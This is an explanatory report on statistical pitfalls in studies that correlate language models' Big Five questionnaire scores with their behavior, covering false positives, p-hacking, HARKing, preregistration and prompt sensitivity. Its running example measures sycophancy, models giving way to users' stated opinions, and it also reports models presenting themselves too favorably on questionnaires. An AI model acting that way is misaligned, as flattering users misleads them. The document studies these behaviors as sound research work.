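# Preregistration and researcher degrees of freedom in studies that link language models' trait scores to their behavior

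## What does it mean for a trait score to predict a language model's behavior?

In recent years, researchers have given large language models personality questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. Most researchers use the Big Five, the standard description of human personality by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. From a model's answers they compute a trait score, which they interpret as the strength of a disposition such as agreeableness. To test whether the score predicts what the model will do, they give the model a second task and check whether scores correlate with outcomes.

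Studies that link language models' trait scores to their behavior leave researchers many defensible choices about design, procedure and analysis. The choices they have not fixed before seeing results are called researcher degrees of freedom. If researchers make these choices after seeing results, a chance pattern can look like a link between trait and behavior. Psychologists faced the same problem in research on people, and one of their remedies was preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses in a time-stamped public document before seeing the data. Whether such remedies suit language models depends on what the studies measure.

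### One study from start to finish

One might suspect that an agreeable model gives way too easily to its user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) expected agreeable models to be more sycophantic because agreeable people seek harmony. There is little direct evidence from people. *The power of social influence*, a replication of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, cites only one recent study of adequate size, in which 102 female college students publicly rated how funny some unfunny cartoons were. The more agreeable students conformed more, and so did the less neurotic ones. Han and colleagues, however, expected sycophancy to rise with neuroticism, so even the direction of a prediction can be open to dispute.

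The measurement starts with questionnaire items, which are single statements that the respondent rates. Han and colleagues showed the model one item at a time and told it to reply with a single number from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). They varied two settings that affect the reply. The system prompt is text that the operator places before the user's message, often to tell the model what role to play. The temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word; near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely one. Han and colleagues used three system prompts (one was empty, and another told the model that it was a helpful assistant) and three temperatures, and they ran each combination three times, which gave 27 answers to every item.

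To see how the questionnaire is scored, suppose it has four items. The model gives 4 to "I trust others", 5 to "I care about people's feelings", 2 to "I suspect hidden motives in others" and 1 to "I insult people". Agreement with the last two statements suggests low agreeableness, so psychologists call them reverse-keyed and subtract each of their ratings from 6. The 2 becomes a 4 and the 1 becomes a 5, and the average of the four numbers, 4.5, is the trait score. Without the subtraction, the average would have been 3. Reverse-keyed items also prevent a model from getting a high score by agreeing with everything. If it answers 5 to all four statements, its score is 3, the middle of the scale.

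Researchers measure the behavior with a criterion task, which is separate from the questionnaire and whose outcome the trait score is supposed to predict. To measure sycophancy, Han and colleagues used moral dilemmas with no objectively correct answer. The model first answers yes or no on its own, then gets the same dilemma again with a remark from the user in favor of the opposite answer. Its sycophancy rate is the share of dilemmas on which it switches. Longer replies, unlike yes-or-no answers, need interpretation, and researchers often use an LLM judge for this, a language model that rates the outputs of other models.

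A correlation requires many pairs of trait scores and sycophancy rates. To get them, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, had each of 13 small models play 275 characters, such as a private equity partner who strips the assets of distressed manufacturers and a therapist who helps victims of domestic abuse. The model, in character, rated 40 agreeableness items, half of them reverse-keyed, and then replied to 4,950 opinions that each ended in an appeal such as "Don't you agree?". A program searched each reply for set phrases and scored it 1 for agreement, 0 for disagreement and 0.5 for anything partial. The average of these scores was the character's sycophancy rate, so each model supplied 275 pairs.

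### Reading the correlation

The correlation coefficient, written r, condenses such pairs into one number between −1 and +1. With x for the trait scores, y for the sycophancy rates and a bar for an average, the formula is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

The numerator grows when characters with above-average trait scores also have above-average sycophancy rates. The denominator keeps r between −1 and +1. If r is near zero, the trait score does not help predict the behavior, at least with a straight line. The square of r is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for.

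For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Shah and colleagues found a very high correlation (r = .87) between the agreeableness of the characters the model played and their sycophancy. The correlation does not measure how often the model gave way. The more agreeable half of the characters had an average sycophancy rate of .09 and the less agreeable half .01, while the same model with no character to play scored .36. The score therefore distinguished the characters well, but nearly all of them gave way less often than the plain assistant. The same character description was used for both the ratings and the replies, which helps explain why the correlation was so high. The result shows that the model carried one description through two tasks. It is harder to establish whether a model's questionnaire answers predict its behavior when it has not been told to play a character.

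Researchers usually report r with a p value, the probability of getting a correlation at least as far from zero as the observed one if there were no link. By convention, they call a result statistically significant when p is below .05. This threshold assumes a single planned test, so it becomes less reliable when researchers make free choices in their analysis. A small p value can also accompany a weak link. For the model MiniCPM4 8B, Shah and colleagues report r = .22 with p = .0002. A correlation this far from zero would be very unlikely if there were no link, yet the trait score accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in sycophancy.

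A confidence interval shows how precisely a study has estimated the correlation. If a study were repeated many times, about 95 percent of the 95 percent intervals calculated from it would contain the true value. By the standard formula, r = .22 from 275 characters has an interval of roughly .10 to .33. If the same correlation came from 13 observations, one for each model, the interval would run from about −.38 to .69, so the data would be compatible with a substantial correlation in either direction.

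A correlation also requires variation in both measures. The smallest model that Shah and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 0.6B, agreed with practically every opinion whichever character it played, so there was almost no variation in behavior for a trait score to predict, and r was .005. Questionnaire scores can also vary too little. Bhandari, Naseem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave the Big Five Inventory, a common 44-item questionnaire, to five models from OpenAI and Meta. All five agreeableness scores fell between 3.8 and 4.0 on the five-point scale, which left almost no variation from which to predict differences in the models' behavior.

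### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result means what the researcher claims. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, divides reliability for language models into consistency over repeated runs, consistency over differently worded prompts with the same meaning, and agreement among items that target the same trait. Models can fail these checks in ways people rarely would. For example, Lin cites work in which changing the label "Case 1" to "(A)" shifted models' moral judgments.

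Reliability is the easier of the two to get, because a researcher can almost produce it by setting the temperature near zero. The model will then tend to return the same rating on every run, even if the rating has no bearing on anything else it does. Lin also mentions models that endorse both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert". Such a model could endorse both on every run. Once the introvert item is reverse-scored, as is usual, the model's extraversion score would land in the middle of the scale and look like a moderate, stable disposition, though it would reflect only a habit of agreeing.

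The trait-behavior link is a statistical association between a trait score and the outcome of a criterion task. It is one kind of evidence for validity, called criterion validity, which is the degree to which a score is associated with an outcome outside the questionnaire that the score should predict.

### What human studies lead one to expect

It would be unfair to expect a language model's questionnaire answers to match its behavior more closely than people's do. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that in people, correlations between broad traits such as the Big Five and a specific behavior rarely exceed about .20. The paper traces this figure partly to Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, which set off a long dispute over whether traits matter at all. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter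 on that dispute, says that Mischel and later critics claimed a ceiling of .30, or at most .40. Mischel's book predates meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of results from many studies, so it is better to look at pooled results.

They fit the lower figure fairly well. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) pooled studies of personality and prosocial behavior in economic games, where players decide how to treat one another with money at stake. These games closely resemble the criterion tasks that researchers give to models. Across traits, the correlations ranged from −.18 to .26. *Big five personality traits and performance*, a synthesis of more than 50 meta-analyses, reports that conscientiousness correlated at .20 with job performance and .28 with academic performance. Extraversion correlated at .14 with job performance and −.01 with academic performance, so a trait can have some predictive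 value for one outcome and none for another.

A correlation of .20 accounts for only 4 percent of the variation in behavior, but it corresponds to predictions that are right 60 percent of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. The 60 percent figure uses the conversion in the W. W. Norton chapter, which equates r = .40 with 70 percent accuracy. The chapter also cites a large review of social psychology experiments in which the typical effect of a situation was r = .21, hardly more than the effect of a trait.

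According to the chapter, traits also predict a person's average behavior better than any single act, because the chance effects of particular occasions tend to cancel out. Shah and colleagues averaged thousands of replies for every character, so their correlations should be compared with human correlations for behavior averaged over many occasions. The .20 for a specific act is too low a standard for them.

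People's stated intentions predict their behavior considerably better than their traits do. An intention item names the act. Kocielnik and colleagues contrast "I see myself as someone who is cautious" with an item about flipping cards carefully in a particular card game. They cite a human correlation of about .47 between such specific intentions and behavior, from a 2001 meta-analysis that averaged 48 tests. *The theory of planned behaviour and discrete food choices* reports a correlation of .45, with a confidence interval of .40 to .49, after pooling 60 correlations between what people intended to eat and what they ate. McDermott (2016) cites an average of .53 across many behaviors and adds that the evidence for intention as a route to changed behavior is less convincing than the correlation.

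| What the questionnaire measures | What it should predict | Correlation in people |
|---|---|---|
| Broad trait | A specific behavior | Rarely above about .20 |
| Various traits | Prosocial choices in economic games | −.18 to .26 |
| Conscientiousness | Job performance | .20 |
| Conscientiousness | Academic performance | .28 |
| Intention to do a specific act | That act | .45 to .53 |

Even the intention figures may somewhat overstate how consistent people are. In many of the underlying studies, participants reported their own later behavior, and the 2001 meta-analysis found weaker predictions when the behavior was observed by someone else or taken from records. Researchers who test models always observe the behavior directly, so a model that fell slightly short of .47 would not clearly be less consistent than a person.

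### Cheap questions and costly behavior

Trait scores are appealing in practice because they take far fewer queries to collect than behavioral tests do. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, the questionnaires took 143,000 queries over all models and characters. The sycophancy test took 17.7 million, about 124 times as many, even though each prompt needed only one short reply. If 40 ratings could stand in for 4,950 replies, a developer could check every new version of a model with a fraction of the queries. Kocielnik and colleagues have this use in mind when they write about models that support medical decisions or give financial advice. They also warn that a company that relies on a questionnaire without knowing when it predicts behavior may certify a model as safe when it is not.

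It therefore matters a great deal whether a reported link is real, and the running example shows that researchers can look for one in many ways. They choose the temperature and the prompts, including the system prompt and the wording of the items. They choose the rules for turning ratings into a trait score and replies into an outcome, such as giving half a point for partial agreement. They also choose the criterion task, which for sycophancy could be a moral dilemma asked twice or an opinion that ends in an appeal for agreement. Finally, they choose the models and any characters the models will play.

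## How can free choices produce a link that is not there?

Each of these choices gives the researcher another way to test the same idea. When a trait score has no link to a behavior, a single planned test still has a 5 percent chance of giving a significant result, called a false positive, at the .05 threshold. The chance is higher if the researcher can run the test in several ways and report whichever result is significant. Psychologists learned how much higher in the early 2010s, when they found that many of their published results did not hold up.

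### The replication crisis

In 2011 the social psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that appeared to show that college students could sense the future. In the first, 100 students guessed on which side of a screen a picture was about to appear. They were right 53.1 percent of the time when the picture was erotic (p = .01) and did no better than chance when it was not. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, list other patterns that Bem could have presented as evidence just as easily, such as better guesses late in the session, which would have suggested learning, or early on, which would have suggested fatigue. Independent trials failed to replicate Bem's experiments.

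Before this, psychologists who reported a failed replication usually had to explain why their result differed from the original. According to *Concerns About Replicability Across Two Crises in Social Psychology*, nobody demanded an explanation in Bem's case because precognition was so implausible, and psychologists increasingly accepted that an original finding could simply be a false positive. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, reported the results of repeating published psychology studies. According to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), 97 percent of the original studies had significant results, but only 36 percent of the replications did, and the effects in the replications were about half as large.

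Free choices are only part of the explanation, because journals also preferred significant results and many of the original samples were small. Small samples make free choices more likely to mislead, since chance patterns are larger in them.

### What four small choices can do

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" and measured their effect on false positives. They simulated 15,000 data sets, each with groups of 20 participants and no real difference between the groups. They analyzed each data set in several ways that a psychology journal would have accepted and counted how often at least one analysis was significant. The last column of the table adds a rough counterpart from research on language models.

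| Choice left open | False positives at p < .05 | Counterpart in a trait study |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcome measures, tested separately and as an average | 9.5% | Two criterion tasks |
| Ten more participants per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | More models after a first look |
| Whether and how to take gender into account | 11.7% | Whether to control for model size |
| Which of three conditions to compare | 12.6% | Which of three prompts to report |
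| All four | 60.7% | |

Any one of these choices alone leaves the false-positive rate below 13 percent, but a researcher who uses all four is more likely than not to find an effect that does not exist. Even at the stricter threshold of p < .01, all four choices together gave a false-positive rate of 21.5 percent.

The simulated researcher in the second row looks at the data only twice. Simmons and colleagues also simulated one who tests at 10 participants per group, then again each time one more is added to each group, up to 50 per group. That researcher got a false positive 22 percent of the time. Someone who adds each newly released language model to a sample and recalculates the correlation is doing much the same thing.

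To show that this works outside a simulation, they ran a real experiment in which students listened to one of two songs and then gave their birth dates. Those who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than those who heard the other song (p = .040), though a song cannot change anyone's age. The short version of the report includes 20 students, two songs and a statistical control for father's age. The full version includes 34 students, a third song and about a dozen survey questions, and it shows that the researchers checked for significance after roughly every 10 participants. Without the control for father's age, the difference was not significant (p = .33).

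The 61 percent figure is a worst case, because in the simulation there is never a real effect and the researcher uses every freedom every time. The share of published findings that are false depends on how often researchers do this and how often they study something real. Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) notes that many articles nonetheless cited the paper to suggest a high rate of false positives in the psychological literature.

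### The arithmetic of many tests

The general rule is simple if the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one carries no information about the others. When no link exists, each test at the .05 level has a .95 chance of correctly finding nothing. All k tests find nothing with probability .95 multiplied by itself k times, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − .95^k

If no real links exist and each independent test has a 5 percent false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 23 percent for 5 tests, 40 percent for 10 and 64 percent for 20. Twenty tests is not many in this field. A Big Five questionnaire gives five trait scores, and correlating each with the outcomes of four criterion tasks takes 20 tests.

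In practice the tests overlap. Two specifications may use the same models and questionnaire answers and differ only in how they count a refusal. If they always agree, the second adds no risk, and the false-positive rate stays at 5 percent. With most pairs, the second test adds some risk, but less than an independent test would. In the first row of the table, the simulated researcher ran three tests on two measures that correlated at .50, and the false-positive rate was 9.5 percent. That is lower than the 14.3 percent that three independent tests would have given, but still nearly double the 5 percent that a reader would assume.

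### A single test can be enough

A researcher who runs only one test can still find a link that is not there if the choice of test depended on the data. Gelman and Loken wrote their paper largely to answer researchers who would say they ran only one test. They write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is all the choices in the analysis, such as which cases to exclude. If the researcher fixes φ in advance, the p value has its usual meaning. If the researcher tries many versions of φ and reports the best, they call it fishing. They think a third situation, T(y; φ(y)), is much more common. Here the researcher runs one test, but φ depends on y, so different data would have led to a different test.

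A p value depends on all the data sets that could have turned up if there were no link, including those the researcher never saw. If the researcher would have chosen a different analysis for some of those data sets, and that analysis would also have been significant, the true false-positive rate is higher than the reported one.

Suppose a researcher plots a trait score against the outcomes of two unrelated criterion tasks, sees a trend in one plot and tests only that one. If the researcher reliably picks the stronger trend by eye, the false-positive rate is 9.75 percent, the same as if they had run both tests and kept the better result.

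A researcher could sensibly leave out a model whose behavior hardly varies, like the smallest one that Shah and colleagues tested. This would feel like ordinary good judgment even if the researcher thought of the reason only after seeing that the model weakened the correlation, and would have kept the model if it had fit the pattern.

Gelman and Loken give the example of a published study in which the psychologists Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink shirts. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile and compared them with all other days. Another team, in the same journal and year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Beall and Tracy also combined red with pink, although a difference in either color alone would have fit their theory. They insisted that they had set out to test one specific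 hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken believe them. But one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones, and Beall and Tracy had not recorded beforehand which one they would test.

Gelman and Loken have some sympathy for the objection that a paper should report what its authors found, whatever they would have done with other data. But they point out that accepting it means giving up the p value. The result is then exploratory, and readers have to judge it by how plausible the effect was to begin with and how noisy the measurements are.

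### Changing the analysis or changing the hypothesis

Psychologists call it p-hacking when a researcher keeps the same hypothesis but adjusts the data or the analysis until a result is significant. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, recall the case of Brian Wansink, whose food laboratory at Cornell University became famous for findings such as that larger plates make people overeat. Investigators found that the laboratory had often resliced and reanalyzed its data until something significant appeared. Eighteen of its papers were retracted, and Wansink resigned. With language models, a researcher can do the same by rewording the prompt, which *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) calls prompt-hacking.

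In hypothesizing after the results are known, or HARKing, a researcher finds a significant result and then writes the paper as if they had predicted it. Every analysis may be standard. For instance, a researcher expects agreeable models to be sycophantic, finds no link, notices that neuroticism correlates with sycophancy, and writes an introduction about neuroticism. Readers see one prediction and one successful test, and can't tell that the study also measured four other traits.

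HARKing also removes the protection that comes from predicting a direction. Among 20 independent tests with no real links, the chance that at least one is significant in the direction predicted beforehand is about 40 percent. If the researcher can explain either direction afterwards, the chance rises to 64 percent. Either direction is easy to explain here. For example, a researcher could argue that higher neuroticism should go with more sycophancy or with less.

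### Why selected correlations are too large

Selection also exaggerates the size of a link, even when the link is real. With n models, a correlation is significant only if it is further from zero than

t / √(t² + n − 2)

where t is the cutoff from standard statistical tables, 2.07 for 25 models and 2.23 for 12. A study of 25 models therefore needs a correlation beyond about .40, and a study of 12 needs one beyond about .58.

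Suppose the true correlation is .20, about the most one can usually expect between a broad human trait and a specific behavior. A study of 25 models can then report a significant positive link only if its estimate is at least twice the true value. By a standard approximation, about 16 percent of such studies would get a significant result, and the positive correlations among them would average just under .50. If journals published only these positive results, the published studies would agree with one another, but every estimate would be far too high. This is probably partly why the effects in the psychology replications shrank by half.

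Even when no link exists, chance can produce correlations about as large as the .45 to .53 that researchers find between people's specific intentions and their actions. Suppose a researcher computes 20 independent correlations across 25 models, all of them truly zero, and keeps the one furthest from zero. The median size of that correlation is slightly above .42. With 12 models, it is about .61.

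### An invented example with 72 specifications

In this invented example, a researcher has 25 models and wants to know whether agreeable ones are more sycophantic. In truth there is no link. The researcher gives the questionnaire with three system prompts: an empty one, one that describes a helpful assistant and one with an instruction to be candid. The trait score can be an average of all the items or only of those that a model answered consistently. The four criterion tasks measure switching sides on moral dilemmas, agreeing with opinions, praising weak essays and retracting correct answers. The researcher can analyze all 25 models, only the 18 newest or only the 12 largest. That makes 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 specifications, and each would look reasonable in a paper.

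If the 72 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 97.5 percent. The tests overlap heavily, so the real chance is lower. But if the four criterion tasks are unrelated to one another, using all four is enough to make the chance of a false positive 18.5 percent, and the other choices can only increase it.

On average, 5 percent of the 72 specifications, or 3.6, will be significant, however much they overlap. But overlap makes the false positives cluster. A chance pattern that appears with one prompt tends to appear with the others too, so many such studies would have no false positives and a few would have a dozen or more. Those few are the most misleading, because a researcher who sees the same link with two prompts and both scoring rules will naturally think it is robust.

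Suppose the best result comes from the essays and the 12 largest models, with r = .61 and p = .035. The paper could then report, with every number correct, that agreeableness strongly predicts excessive praise among large models.

Results can differ just as widely across real specifications. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift toward a number mentioned earlier. Nine models, three system prompts, five questions and a few other choices gave 2,430 specifications. On Vaccaro's index, zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the number, to above 1. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies and reported consistent, humanlike anchoring. Some of this spread presumably reflects real differences between models and between questions,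 so it does not prove that anchoring in models is an illusion, nor does Vaccaro claim this.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) could count errors because it had human labels for comparison. The study had 18 language models label texts for 37 social science tasks, with five to seven prompts per task, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing on economics than another's. For 94.4 percent of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. With only the seven best models, the figure was 69.7 percent. These models are now old, and labeling texts is closer to what an LLM judge does than to answering a questionnaire.

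Selection explains only part of the 94.4 percent. Even a single prompt given to GPT-4o, one of the best models in the study, produced a false positive about 26 percent of the time on average. The models mislabeled texts systematically, and a p value does not reflect that kind of error. A trait study that relies on an LLM judge could therefore have a false-positive rate well above 5 percent even if its author makes no choices based on the results.

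Repeating such a study exactly does not expose the problem. Thomas and colleagues point out that anyone who runs the reported configuration on the same model may well get similar outputs, even though the researcher chose that configuration because it gave the desired answer.

### Free choices can also hide a link

Researchers who believe that personality questionnaires are meaningless for language models may be as pleased with a null result, one that is not significant, as others are with a large correlation. There is some evidence that scientists select for null results when they prefer them. In *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred*, Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues (2019) looked at 250 articles on animal behavior in which researchers had tested whether their experimental groups differed at the outset, for instance in body size. Because the researchers had assigned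 the animals at random, about 12 of the articles should have reported a significant difference by chance, but only four did. Chuard and colleagues think researchers most likely left out tests that showed a difference, though they cannot rule out that some adjusted the data until the difference went away.

The easiest way to miss a real link is to use few models. If the true correlation is .20, a study of 25 models fails to reach significance about 84 percent of the time, and a study of 12 about 91 percent of the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting it requires roughly 194 models. A null result from a small study is weak evidence that no link exists. For example, if the correlation across 25 models is .10, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −.31 to .48.

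A noisy criterion task makes matters worse, because random error in either measure pulls the correlation toward zero:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the trait score × reliability of the outcome)

Reliability runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfectly repeatable measure. An outcome might have a reliability of only .5, perhaps because each model answered a handful of dilemmas once. Even if the trait score is perfectly reliable, a true correlation of .20 would then shrink to about .14, and the researcher would need about twice as many models to detect it.

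The task can also be a poor test of the claim. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, describe a dispute about whether survey questions about "being a voter" raise turnout more than questions about "voting". Bryan had found this effect just before two prominent elections. Other researchers found no effect in a sample more than 14 times as large, but they ran their test mostly before uncompetitive primaries, where being a voter carries little prestige. They tried again with more prominent elections and again reported no effect. Bryan and colleagues reanalyzed these later data, keeping only people surveyed the day before the election, as in the original design, and found the effect in many of the most obvious specifications. They were defending Bryan's own finding, and restricting the data to one day is itself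 a choice, though they used methods meant to limit the influence of such choices. A trait study has the same weakness if it tests agreeableness with a card game that involves no other players.

Choices in the analysis can also hide a real link. In the invented study, a cautious researcher might divide the .05 significance threshold by 72, the number of specifications. With 25 models, a correlation would then have to exceed about .63 to be significant, and a true correlation of .20 would have less than a 1 percent chance of producing a significant result. Bryan and colleagues give unnecessarily strict thresholds and large numbers of control variables as examples of choices that look rigorous but favor a null result. They add that researchers can preregister all of these choices, so preregistration does not guarantee that a study was able to detect the link it tested.

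## How much does a trait score depend on the prompt and the scoring rule?

After choosing the models and the criterion task, a researcher still has to decide how to ask the questions and how to score the answers. A decision that raises every model's trait score by the same amount leaves the scores' correlation with behavior unchanged, but one that raises some models' scores and lowers others' can change it. The five agreeableness scores that Bhandari and colleagues found all lay between 3.8 and 4.0, so even small shifts can reorder the models.

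### Wording and language

In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave the Big Five Inventory to 13 small models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Each model played five characters. For every character and item, the researchers tried all 625 combinations of five versions each of the instruction, the item, the answer labels and the character description. The versions were meant to be equivalent. The researchers wrote the alternative character descriptions themselves and took most of the other versions from published research.

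The study recorded the probability that each model gave to each of the five answers and measured how far it moved from one prompt to another. If half the probability moves from answer 3 to answer 4, the distance is 0.5. The average distance between two equivalent prompts ranged from 0.50 to 1.05, depending on the model. The instruction and the answer labels usually mattered more than the wording of the item or the character. For many items, these supposedly irrelevant changes explained more of the variation than the choice of character did.

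That comparison may be somewhat unfair to the models. One character was a 28-year-old who likes photography, yoga and late-night coding, and it is hard to tell from that how neurotic she is. The distances are also for single items, and some of the movement would cancel out in a trait score that averages eight to ten of them. But the Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instruction and the Llama models to the answer labels, and such differences can change how the models rank.

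In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (September 2026), Shao, Tao and colleagues gave seven questionnaires to nine models, including larger commercial ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave them in English and Chinese, five times with each of two matched prompts. The English prompts hardly differ. One begins "You are now completing" and the other "Please complete the following". Scores changed relatively little for GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, and more for other models, sometimes mainly in one language. A questionnaire on moral values was the most sensitive, while those on social dominance and sadistic impulses were fairly stable.

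These differences are hard to attribute to wording alone. Shao and colleagues averaged absolute differences, and that average would be above zero even for two identical prompts, because answers vary from run to run. They also used the first prompt in April and the second in June, and acknowledge that the companies may have changed the models in between.

Switching languages is a much bigger change. On average, models scored higher on extraversion and respect for authority in Chinese, and higher on agreeableness and emotional stability in English, but the size of the shift varied by model. *AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that, in older models, scores on 43 of 112 subscales differed from the English scores by 5 to 20.2 percent in other languages.

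However, the answers follow patterns that differ between models. When Shao and colleagues trained a program on four runs and gave it the answers from a fifth, it identified which of the nine models had produced them more than 80 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. It was right in up to 78 percent of cases when trained on one language and tested on the other. But the program could draw on 157 items at once, and a model can be recognizable from all its answers even if its rank on agreeableness changes.

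### Order and labels of the answers

Early studies found that answer format affected models' trait scores. The review *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites 2024 work by Gupta and colleagues in which personality profiles changed when letters replaced numbers as answer labels or the scale ran in the opposite direction. The survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) reports that Huang and colleagues tested 2,500 combinations of instructions, items, languages, labels and orders around the same time.

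Schwager and colleagues (2026) found that labels still matter in small models, but they did not test the order of the answers. A researcher can control for order by asking each item twice, once with the answers in each order, and averaging the two scores. If a model tends to choose whichever answer comes first, the two errors roughly cancel.

### One item at a time or many

Shao and colleagues sent every item as a separate request. Other researchers ask the items one after another in a single conversation, or put the whole questionnaire into one prompt. Both of these methods leave the model's earlier answers in its context, so the order of the items can affect the score.

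In the 2026 conference paper *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues shuffled the questions 250 times and asked them in sequence at temperature zero. Larger models answered more consistently, but even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 points on the five-point scale. In the abstract of an earlier 2025 version, the researchers put the average shift from reordering at 20 percent of the scale. In the published abstract, they say only that the shifts can be large.

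The Big Five Inventory measures agreeableness with nine items. If the deviations on different items were independent, a standard deviation of 0.3 per item would become 0.1 for the average of all nine, which is half the range of the five scores that Bhandari and colleagues found. The real standard deviation of the average could well be higher, because an early answer may push several later ones in the same direction.

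In *CAPE* (2025), grouping the questions by trait shifted the profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, but the profiles of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo stayed stable, as people's do. All four models are now old.

The evidence on long conversations is mixed. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues found that keeping earlier questions in the conversation made small models' answers more variable. *Personality at Scale*, an earlier paper by Tosato, Lemay and colleagues (2024), reported that this effect reversed in large models when the questions came one at a time. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the self-reports of models playing characters changed by an average of no more than 0.20 points between the 6th and 18th turns of a conversation. But observers' ratings of the characters with the most pronounced traits fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, so a model's behavior can change even when its self-report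 stays steady.

### Temperature and number of runs

In *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) gave a Big Five questionnaire to six small models at 21 temperatures between 0 and 2. As temperature increased, neuroticism scores fell (r = −.59), extraversion scores rose (r = .50), and the other three traits showed no clear trend. They collected only one answer per item at each temperature, so each score is noisy.

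In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, a November study of 22 models, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) ran each questionnaire three times at each available temperature. Scores for broad personality traits were very stable, while those for depression and anxiety varied most. They could not use the same temperatures for every model because some, such as GPT-5.5, did not offer a temperature of zero. A study that requires a temperature of zero has to exclude such models, which changes the sample.

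Averaging more runs reduces random variation, and the average of nine runs has a third of the standard deviation of a single run. Tosato and colleagues found that reasoning before answering usually made models' answers more variable, so repetition has become more important with models that reason. Repetition does not remove a shift that the prompt causes every time.

### Refusals and unusable answers

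Models sometimes refuse to answer or give replies that a scoring program can't read. In the September study, 13.3 percent of items still had no valid answer after up to five attempts. The share was 37.8 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and it was higher in English than in Chinese. It also differed by trait, at 27.4 percent for emotional stability and below 3.4 percent for social dominance.

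Shao and colleagues told the models to reply "N/A" if an item had no stable counterpart in an AI model, but they asked again after each "N/A" and kept the first valid number. If a model would reply "N/A" to an item 60 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, five attempts would still produce a number in 92 percent of cases. The rule therefore overstates how readily a model describes itself.

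They then averaged whatever items remained for each trait, so two models' agreeableness scores may come from different items. For example, a model that skips every question about feelings gets a score based on how polite and trusting it is. Tosato and colleagues instead discarded an entire run if any answer was invalid, which keeps the items the same but leaves fewer runs for models that refuse often.

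A researcher can also reword the prompt until models give more valid answers. Xie and colleagues raised the share of valid answers from 70.12 to 90.40 percent by telling models to play someone taking a psychological test. On items that the models answered under both prompts, score increases averaged 3.3 percent and decreases averaged 2.1 percent. Nobody can measure how the new prompt affected items that the models had previously refused, because there is no earlier answer to compare.

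### Reverse-keyed items and desirable answers

Reverse-keyed items cancel out a model's tendency to agree with statements only if a scale has as many of them as ordinary items. In the Big Five Inventory, four of the nine agreeableness items are reverse-keyed, but only two of the ten openness items are. If a model rates every statement half a point too high, its agreeableness score rises by about 0.06 and its openness score by 0.3. Models that differ only in how readily they agree can therefore look as if they differ in openness.

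Reverse-keying does not correct for a preference for socially desirable answers. A model with this preference agrees that it is forgiving and disagrees that it insults people, and both answers raise its agreeableness score. In 2024, Salecha and colleagues reported that models showed this bias in Big Five surveys, much as people do. Later models show it too, and 18 of the 22 models in the November study had elevated scores on a scale designed to detect people who present themselves too favorably. Tosato and colleagues found that larger models describe themselves as more agreeable and less neurotic than smaller ones, sometimes beyond the usual human range.

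### Ratings or probabilities

A researcher can score the answer a model gives or the probabilities it assigns to each possible answer. Suppose a model gives answer 4 a probability of .6 and answer 5 a probability of .4. At temperature zero it always answers 4, but the probability-weighted average is 4.4. Models often also give some probability to replies that are not on the scale. In the models that Schwager and colleagues tested, this share was typically 10 to 15 percent, and in two of them it was over 30 percent. They left it out and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

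Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, moved further from ratings. They studied eight open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters and built two profiles of each. For the first profile, they used a long and a short questionnaire on the Big Five, and a long and a short one on ten basic values, such as benevolence and power. They asked each item with the answer options in both orders and averaged the ratings.

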